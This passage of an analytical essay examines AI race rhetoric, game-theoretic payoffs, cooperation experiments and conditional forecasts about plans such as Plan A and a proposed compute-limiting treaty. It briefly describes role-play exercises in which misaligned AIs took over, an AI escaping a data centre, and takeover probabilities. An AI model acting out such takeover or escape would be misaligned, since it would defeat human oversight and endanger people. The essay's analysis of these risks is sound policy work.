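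The prophecy can be self-fulfilling only if expectations matter, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in stages that they do. They begin with the prisoner's dilemma that supporters of racing have in mind and adjust the payoffs as they go. They intend only the order of the payoffs to matter, but the specific numbers also give a threshold at each stage.

| Stage of the argument | Neither races | Racing alone | Both race | Holding back alone | Chance of the rival holding back must exceed |
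|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | No chance is high enough |
| Racing is more dangerous than its supporters think | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | No chance is high enough |
| Winning may not bring domination | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | No chance is high enough |
| Cooperation brings benefits of its own | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |

In the third row, holding back is never better than racing, and it is equally good only if the rival is certain to hold back too. Holding back becomes the better choice for a hopeful player in the last row, where Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5. They argue that cooperation and deterrence would limit the risks, and that cooperation might also make war less likely. Someone who accepts their account of the dangers of racing, but doubts that cooperation would bring these benefits, can still think racing is better. Dung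 and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open what a country should do if it is certain its rival will race.

Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, makes a similar argument about what AI companies say in public. They talk about winning to get support from the US government, but Chinese leaders can hear them too. If those leaders came to believe that falling behind in AI meant permanent foreign domination, they would have reason to do whatever they could to catch up, or to stop everyone's progress by disrupting the production of advanced chips. Werner sees signs of this escalation in China's limits on exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need, and in its $47.5 billion chip fund of May 2024.

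Werner presents the export limits as retaliation for American trade measures, including controls on chip exports, so they are better evidence that China reacts to American policy than that it reacts to what American executives say. Another of Merton's examples fits the situation better than the bank. White trade unionists in the United States kept Black workers out of their unions because they expected them to break strikes. Shut out of union jobs, many Black workers had little choice but to work for employers whose staff were on strike. A text from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, also warns that defining relations with the United States primarily as a race will reinforce mistrust.

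Talk of inevitability has also reached legislators. Leach (2026) studied six Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024 in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*. William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia told senators that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, acknowledged that some experts wanted a pause but said, "I don't think it's going to happen." He compared AI to a gold rush with no rules and very few law enforcers.

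Leach concludes that belief in inevitability led Blumenthal to dismiss laws that would slow AI down. In his comparison, Blumenthal also identified what was missing, and a senator is unusually well placed to supply it. In September 2023, less than two months after he made the comparison, he and Senator Josh Hawley proposed requiring developers of advanced AI to have a licence. His pessimism about a pause did not stop him from trying to regulate AI, though it may have limited what he was willing to try.

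### What players do when they expect the worst

In 2001 the economists Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr published an experiment on how much people's cooperation depends on what others do. They put 44 students into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens to keep or put into a common project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 to every member, so the contributor lost 0.6 per token while the group as a whole gained. In money terms this is a prisoner's dilemma with four players. The students filled in a table with the amount they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the others.

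About half of the players contributed more when the others did, and roughly 30 per cent gave nothing no matter what the others did. Expectations therefore mattered to half the players, even though players who cared only about money would have had no reason to consider what the others gave. A gloomy forecast could make these players give less, but the free-riders would still give nothing if the forecast were hopeful.

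Manfred Milinski and several colleagues tested the effect of fear in 2008 with 30 groups of six students. According to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, each player started with €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a climate fund in each of ten rounds. If a group collected €120, its members kept whatever they had left. If the group fell short, they risked losing all of it. Five of the ten groups facing a 90 per cent risk of loss reached the target, compared with one of ten at 50 per cent and none at 10 per cent.

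Each player's fair share of the target is €20. If a player expects the other five to pay their combined share of €100 with probability q, then at a 90 per cent risk, paying the fair share leaves the player with an average of 2 + 18q euros, and paying nothing leaves €4. Paying is therefore better when q is above 1/9. This calculation ignores the chance to adjust between rounds. At a 50 per cent risk, paying the fair share is at best as good as paying nothing, and only if the others are certain to pay. At a 10 per cent risk, everyone earns more on average if nobody pays.

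Fear therefore made cooperation worthwhile, as it does for the developers in the table above, but did not guarantee it. Half the groups at the highest risk still failed, even though a player needed very little confidence in the others for paying to be worthwhile.

Fear of a catastrophe may not lead people to cooperate if they don't know where the danger begins. In another laboratory game about climate negotiations, players almost always avoided catastrophe when they knew exactly where the dangerous threshold lay, even if they were unsure how bad crossing it would be. When they did not know where it lay, cooperation collapsed. This is discouraging for AI, where people disagree about how bad a disaster would be and also have no agreed way of telling how capable a system has to be before it becomes dangerous.

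In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, groups did better when their members could tell each other how they felt and what they expected. The messages had no effect on committed free-riders, but they helped cooperative players keep contributing when the group had fallen behind and failure was approaching. A discouraging forecast would probably do the most harm at that point.

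### Frightening messages

Outside the laboratory games, most of the evidence on alarming messages comes from health campaigns. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 248 samples totalling more than 27,000 people. On average, messages designed to frighten people shifted their attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations in the intended direction, a fairly small effect. The effect was 0.43 when the message also said that the recommended action would work or that the audience could carry it out, and 0.21 when it said neither.

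*A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000) found that frightening people can also make them avoid the subject or resist the message, and that they are most defensive when the message is very frightening and gives them little reason to think they can do anything. Tannenbaum and colleagues, however, found no conditions in which fear backfired overall. On their evidence, a frightening message without a remedy is less effective but not harmful. A later meta-analysis suggests that people are more likely to act if told that the recommended action works, but that telling them they can do it makes no difference.

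A gloomy message may also encourage easy actions more than ones that take effort. In a study published in 2024, Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues tested eleven short interventions on more than 59,000 people in 63 countries. One intervention presented the consequences of climate change in a way meant to provoke negative emotions. It had the largest effect on how many people shared climate information on social media, raising sharing by about 12 per cent. The researchers also gave participants a tedious task and paid for trees to be planted according to how much of it they did. None of the interventions increased this effort, and the gloomy one reduced it.

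If warnings about AI work the same way, they will produce plenty of posts and signatures but less of the slow work that verification needs. This is a guess, because the tree task took a few minutes, while building verification devices would be a paid job.

### Messages about an AI race

The experiment closest to the question is in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* (January 2019), by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe. The researchers told all their American respondents that, according to leading analysts, an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead. Others read that the race could raise the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk. Another group read about the same risk, with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

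Only the Musk version had a clear effect, a 27 per cent reduction in agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI. None of the messages did much to increase support for cooperation with China, and the Hawking version had little effect even though it described the same danger. The result only weakly supports the idea that a higher race risk makes racing less attractive, because the effect seems to depend on the messenger or the phrasing. The experiment also cannot show how calling AI development a race affects people, because even the control group had read that a race was beginning.

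There appears to be no available experiment from 2025 or 2026 that compares "inevitable" with "difficult", or describes the same competition with and without the word "race". The nearest recent work concerns jobs. According to ScienceBlog, experiments by Armin Granulo suggest that people's beliefs about AI can change when they hear that democratic choices can shape its course. But in a study by Zhang and Anil Menon, warnings that transformative AI might arrive as early as 2026 made workers only slightly more worried. The warnings did not significantly change their views on government safety nets, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025).

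Another study, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), tested warnings about different dangers on 1,063 people. It reports that warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and that warnings about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. This suggests that many people do not respond to a high race risk in the way Jonas hoped, though the test did not establish whether they disbelieved it, felt helpless or preferred not to think about it.

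In FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), messages did give people a stronger sense of control. Participants in focus groups and interviews read that AI is a computer process for finding patterns in data and is not conscious. Some had expected AI to take over human society but began to speak of it as a technology that people can control. They also became less afraid of a takeover, which the institute welcomes. Anyone who thinks a takeover is a serious danger would see a trade-off, because the message raised people's sense of control partly by lowering the race risk they perceived. The institute's *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) shows that its surveys of 7,867 adults tested messages about bias, so they don't show how people respond to talk of a race.

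The fear of losing to China may sway voters less than politicians assume. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) found that most voters favour stricter rules even if they risk losing America's lead. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that support for oversight held up when pollsters framed the question differently, though the institute campaigns for such oversight. But RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that most respondents consider American leadership in AI very important.

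### From volunteers to executives and governments

Few people set the pace of AI, and they know far more about each other than students in a laboratory experiment do. They can call their rivals, hire their rivals' former staff and watch what their rivals release. A newspaper column predicting that nobody will slow down probably affects them less than a competitor's next model.

If any forecasts of failure fulfil themselves, they are most likely to be those of the executives and officials in the AI race, because their forecasts also reveal something about their own plans. When Amodei says that an enforceable agreement with adversaries is very hard to get, his competitors learn something about what Anthropic is likely to do. They would not learn any competitor's plans from a columnist who wrote the same sentence.

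Executives and officials also answer to boards, investors or voters. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues (2016) repeated the climate game with representatives who played on behalf of their groups and could be voted out after each game. The groups tended to elect selfish players, who contributed little and left fairer players to make up nearly all of the shortfall. Fairer players can save a climate fund this way because every euro counts equally, whoever contributes it. The same approach would not work for AI, because a cautious developer cannot offset another developer's dangerous system by taking more care with its own.

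The health studies apply poorly to AI developers for a related reason. Someone who is afraid of a disease can get vaccinated whatever other people do, so it is enough to tell them that the vaccine works. A developer that slows down is safer only if the others slow down too or if it can affect the result alone. To that developer, "action works" is a claim about its rivals, and it will want evidence.

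Laboratory games are a better guide to how people make such decisions than to how often cooperation succeeds. They give good reason to think that many people cooperate only if they expect others to, and that a larger danger makes cooperation more likely when people know what they must do to avoid it. But the success rate in Milinski's experiment, five groups out of ten, is not an estimate of the chance that the United States and China will agree, because the students knew the target, the risk and the deadline, and could see what everyone had paid after every round.

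Events in 2026 count against the simplest version of Harris's worry. Six companies signed the White House accord in the same month as the online panic about p(doom). The panic may have had nothing to do with the accord, but loud predictions of disaster did not stop the companies from cooperating in a small way.

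## How can the argument be put in conditional form without breeding fatalism?

People who warn about an AI race usually want others to fear it without concluding that nobody will hold back. A conditional statement can help by giving the risk from a race separately from the odds of coordination, so that a listener can be alarmed by the risk and still try to improve the odds.

### The parts of a conditional statement

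Take the forecast "there is an 83 per cent chance that the race ends in disaster". A pessimist who thinks a pause would work, like the one in Case 1, could say this instead:

> If the race goes on, the chance of disaster is 90 per cent. If the United States and China begin a verified pause before AI can do AI research without people, the chance is 20 per cent, which includes the risk that the pause breaks down. The chance of such a pause is 10 per cent, so the overall chance of disaster is 83 per cent. Only the two governments can agree on a pause, but engineers can start building the verification equipment now, and legislators can fund it. A successful trial of the equipment would lower the 20 per cent figure, and a reliable way to detect hidden goals in an AI would lower the 90 per cent figure.

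The longer version gives the chance of disaster with and without the intervention, the chance that the parties will carry it out, who can do so, and what evidence would change the numbers. Unlike the bare forecast, it shows that a pause would lower the risk by 70 percentage points, and a critic can say which number is wrong.

The table shows how this pessimist might respond to different news. All the figures are only illustrative.

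| News | Chance of a pause | Risk with a pause | Risk without one | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 10% | 20% | 90% | 83% |
| The two governments agree on inspections | 50% | 20% | 90% | 55% |
| Researchers learn to detect hidden goals | 10% | 10% | 60% | 55% |
| Inspectors miss a hidden data centre in a trial | 10% | 50% | 90% | 86% |

Either an agreement on inspections or a way to detect hidden goals would bring the overall risk down to 55 per cent. But after an agreement, the outcome would depend heavily on whether governments went on to pause, while after an advance in detection, a pause would still be unlikely and safety work during the race would matter more. The failed trial raises the overall risk by only three points, which someone following only that figure would hardly notice, but it cuts the benefit of a pause from 70 points to 40.

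A conditional forecast has to state its condition exactly. Kokotajlo's 15 per cent is the chance of total catastrophe given Plan A, while Lifland's 28 per cent is the chance of an AI takeover if the United States attempts Plan A. They may disagree, but they are also estimating different things, because a government can attempt Plan A and fail to achieve it. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, put the risk of takeover at 7 per cent under a different Plan A and 75 per cent under a Plan E, in which hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort. Greenblatt later helped to write *AI 2040*, but its plans differ from these, so the figures for plans with the same letter should not be compared.

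The estimate of risk with the lever must also include the risk if the lever fails. Tom Davidson, a critic of Plan A, compares the computing power that would build up during a slowdown to dry tinder. Suppose a pause has a 75 per cent chance of holding, with a 5 per cent risk of disaster if it holds and 65 per cent if it breaks down. The overall risk with a pause is then 20 per cent, as in the example. That is far lower than the risk of racing for someone who puts that risk at 90 per cent, but twice as high for someone who puts it at 10 per cent. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, expresses doubt that speed is the main cause of risk and predicts that knowledge of alignment will matter. Kokotajlo thinks a failed deal would leave the world no worse off, partly because researchers would have learned more in the meantime.

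### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states the risk but not what could reduce it. The conditional is still useful because "anyone" includes careful and well-meaning developers. A developer who believed it would have no reason to want to win the race.

The book's thesis contains another condition, which its title omits. It is about superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" and today's understanding of AI, as quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Someone who remembers only the book's title may conclude that superintelligence would always be fatal and that only a permanent ban could help. The full thesis allows for better techniques, and a pause could give researchers time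 to find them.

Scher and colleagues, who work at Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, turn this conditional into a draft treaty. The AI Futures Project links to it as an example of Plan S, for "shut it all down". The draft bans new training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about four times the upper limit. Outside monitored facilities, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 AI chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

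Limiting computing power would not be enough, because better algorithms have cut the operations needed for a given capability to about a third each year. If that continued for three years, a training run at the limit could do what once took about 27 times as much computing. The draft therefore also restricts research that leads towards superintelligence. Governments would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering.

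Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the two countries paused together but did not enforce the limits elsewhere, the next developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up. Their draft therefore calls for the two countries to lead a coalition that would press all others to comply. They also suggest what evidence could justify lifting the limits, such as a several-year record of solving alignment problems and agreement that the methods work.

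They say that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist, but they do not say how likely the treaty is. They also argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify the treaty, so a reader can support it without believing the book's title.

Their central claim depends on when the agreement is implemented. In November 2025 they believed the agreement would be technically sufficient "if implemented today", but they warned that advances in AI could make it less effective. A reader in December 2026 therefore has to ask whether it would still be enough.

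### Amodei's dice

In his November essay, Amodei argues that the risk of disaster from AI depends on how carefully developers train and test their models, how well they can see what a model is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that building AI is like "rolling a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster.

This clearly rejects fatalism but leaves room for forecasts. A driver's risk of crashing depends on the driver's choices, and insurers still estimate how often drivers choose badly. Scher and colleagues cite Amodei's own estimate of a 10 to 25 per cent chance that something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation.

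Amodei's claim that the right choices can make the risks "very small" describes the risk only if those choices are made. It doesn't cover how likely companies and governments are to make them. The claim also needs to specify the choices, since he and Lifland disagree about whether they must include a deal with China.

### From *AI 2027* to *AI 2040*

The AI Futures Project moved from a forecast, *AI 2027*, to a recommendation, *AI 2040*, in 15 months. Even in the forecast, Kokotajlo and colleagues included two endings, "race" and "slowdown." *AI 2040* assumes that governments adopt the plan, which Alexander calls a wish list in his post *Introducing Plan A*.

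Some details are partly recommendation and partly prediction, as Kokotajlo explains in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. In the scenario, the United States shares the profits of AI with its citizens and pays foreigners less. The project recommends sharing with both, but the unequal split is a guess about what Americans would accept. Kokotajlo admits that the project could have made such distinctions clearer.

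The scenario also covers what happens if governments choose something else. Under Plan D, American companies race as fast as they can. Under Plan C, they slow down by no more than a few months, to keep their lead over China. Plan B adds sabotage and other measures to hold China back. In the project's short scenarios for these three plans, talks with China fail because the United States will not let China verify American compliance. Allowing that verification is therefore, in the project's view, the most important concession for avoiding the race.

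Kokotajlo also says he might favour something more like Plan S if he became convinced that agreements could last for decades. He would want a faster plan if a ten-year slowdown meant simply trusting the Chinese government not to cheat.

Some of the evidence for the project's conditional comes from about 100 role-playing exercises in which people played governments, companies and AIs. In roughly ten, the American and Chinese players began with an informal agreement to try something like Plan A, and those exercises went much better on average. A few still failed. In one, governments restricted computing power without checking how developers used what remained, and researchers made little progress on alignment. Then a new administration lifted the restrictions, and misaligned AIs took over. The exercises can expose weaknesses in a plan, but they cannot show how hard alignment is, because the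 person playing the AIs decides whether they are aligned.

### When readers drop the "if"

People can drop the condition from a conditional projection, as they did with the climate scenario RCP8.5. Scientists use it to work out how much the planet would warm if greenhouse gas emissions were very high. According to the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2021), scientific and popular writers widely called it "business as usual", which made it sound like the outcome to expect without new policies.

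Hausfather and Peters (2020), in *Emissions*, asked people to stop presenting this worst case as the most likely outcome. According to Scientific American, one of their concerns was that doing so could make goals such as those of the Paris Agreement look less achievable than they are. Mann (2020) objected in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, contrasting the 3°C of warming Hausfather expected under business as usual with the usually cited 3 to 5°C. The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, was happy to drop the term "business as usual" but did not find the change very substantive.

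Their dispute was partly about what would happen by default, and writers on AI face the same difficulty. "If the race goes on" could mean a race with no rules or one with the audits and incident reports that companies and legislators have already promised. A writer who describes the risk without naming a way to reduce it should say which of these they assume.

Readers have dropped conditions from the AI scenarios too. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to *AI 2027* explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI, not a firm date. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that *AI 2040* says people "can't stave off" superintelligence but can slow it down. Kokotajlo's view is less absolute. He thinks a complete shutdown probably would not last, and Plan A allows a pause to continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved.

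Writers cannot stop people from shortening a claim, but they can supply a short version that keeps the condition. "A pause would cut the risk from 90 per cent to 20" is short enough for a headline. It is also probably harder to shorten badly than "if nobody pauses, the risk is 90 per cent", which becomes an unconditional forecast when the first three words are dropped.

### Conditions that nobody expects to be met

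A writer who says "we will be safe if every country stops" may expect disaster and be avoiding saying so. The statement is little comfort if the condition is unlikely to be met, just as "the patient will live if a donor heart arrives tonight" is little comfort when no donor is in sight. On a Lawfare podcast, host Kevin Frazier teased Kokotajlo for assuming that governments would adopt his plan, saying "if only all policy ideas" could have that advantage.

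Kokotajlo replied that many plans prove unworkable when someone works through the details of carrying them out. Assuming that governments adopt a plan lets writers look for faults that would matter even if the politics went well. This is a good reason to write the scenario, but the odds of adoption still have to appear beside it, as they do for Plan A.

Low odds can also change. Kokotajlo thinks people in Washington know what is politically possible now but are bad at predicting what will be possible after AI has transformed things. In the role-playing exercises, leaders often reversed their position after an incident such as an AI escaping from a data centre, though usually too late. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz answers the objection that the plan is "never gonna happen" with "Not with that attitude". That is a fair reply to a senator, whose attitude affects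 the odds, but a forecaster with no influence on the senator would still need to estimate them.

A long list of conditions can hide a pessimistic forecast even if each condition is likely to be met. *We need breadth first AI safety plans* makes this criticism of Google's April 2025 safety plan, listing eight conditions and arguing that the plan fails if any one of them does. If each condition independently had a 90 per cent chance of being met, the chance of meeting all eight would be 43 per cent; at 80 per cent each, it would be 17 per cent. Multiplying in this way can be too pessimistic, because real conditions often go together. For example, a government that accepts inspections is more likely to accept limits as well. The better remedy is a plan with alternatives, since two independent methods that each have a 50 per cent chance of working give a 75 per cent chance that at least one works.

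### Claims that nothing could refute

The claim "The race will end in disaster unless something changes" cannot be refuted, because something always changes. If disaster never comes, the writer can say that some new law or accident prevented it.

The remedy is to say in advance which change would count, by what date, and what should follow. People can then score conditional forecasts like any others, ignoring those whose conditions were not met. If a forecaster gives 80 per cent to each of 20 outcomes and the conditions for ten are met, about eight of those ten should occur. This works for forecasts such as "if inspectors get access to these data centres, they will find a hidden training run within a month". Nobody can observe the same world both with and without a pause, but the argument for a pause depends on smaller claims about inspections, catching up and alignment research, and people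 can test many of these.

Amodei makes a conditional promise that is hard to check. He believes that people can build AI safely, and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He does not say in that passage what evidence would change this belief, so an outsider could not tell whether Anthropic was ignoring its own condition. A promise to stop if an outside evaluator found that a model had failed a named test would be easier to enforce.

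### "We will stop if others do"

Suppose two AI companies each promise to stop racing once the other has stopped. Both can keep racing forever without breaking their promises. The condition protects each company from falling behind, but each can also use it as an excuse to wait for the other to stop.

With more companies, a small difference in the wording of one promise can decide the result. Imagine that one of ten companies will stop whatever the others do, another will stop once one company has, another once two have, and so on up to nine. The first stops, the second follows, and eventually all ten stop. Now suppose the second company decides to wait for two others instead of one. Only the first company stops, although nine of the ten promises are unchanged. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described such chains in 1978, using riots as the example.

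Companies can avoid the deadlock by promising to stop on the same day if inspectors confirm that the others are ready. Or one company can go first with a step it can take without losing too much, as Anthropic did with its six-week delay. Kokotajlo has come to favor going first for governments as well. He now wishes that *AI 2040* had shown the United States regulating its own companies before asking China to do the same, because China would take the request more seriously if the United States had already made some of the sacrifice itself. He concedes that this would help China catch up slightly, but says Chinese progress depends so much on American progress that both would slow down.

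If one side goes first, its rival may accept the advantage and offer nothing in return, and a lead of around six months does not allow a long wait. An opening step should therefore have a review date. An offer such as "We will pause for two months and extend the pause if you admit inspectors" limits the loss, and the other side cannot claim that it is waiting for somebody to start.

### Hopeful wording and honest odds

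A conditional can also make the future look better than its author believes. "If governments adopt Plan A, we have an 85 per cent chance of avoiding total catastrophe" follows from Kokotajlo's estimate and sounds encouraging. But the authors put the odds of something like Plan A at 5 to 20 per cent, so the chance that governments adopt it and avoid catastrophe is only between 4 and 17 per cent. Any further chance of avoiding catastrophe has to come from cases where governments don't adopt it.

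The project included those odds even though a low chance of success does not help to sell a plan. Its members also avoid making the plan sound safe. The summary from 80,000 Hours describes it as "playing Russian roulette with everyone", which is close to the literal odds, since one bullet in six chambers gives a 17 per cent chance of death. The AI Futures Project calls Plan A the least bad plan it knows of. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, asks for rival scenarios, "some predictive, and some prescriptive", to make that comparison easier to check.

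Readers have a reason to trust a number or a phrase less if it was chosen to keep people hopeful, even when the hope does some good. This applies to Alexander's 20 per cent, since he admits he is attached to it. A writer known for encouraging people will also find it harder to convince them when the news really is good.

An author who thinks the condition will probably not be met must give an unconditional forecast alongside the conditional, because most readers will otherwise assume that a remedy described at length has a reasonable chance. The unconditional forecast is also necessary when the author has already given an overall figure elsewhere, or when the audience has to plan for whatever happens. An author who has no idea how likely the condition is should say so, and can still give the risks with and without the remedy.

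The plain forecast is less useful to the person who makes the decision. An American president deciding whether to seek a pause needs to know how China would respond and how much a pause would help, but not how likely American presidents are to seek one. A European government has no say in that decision, so it needs that probability to judge how much to spend on preparing for the race to continue.
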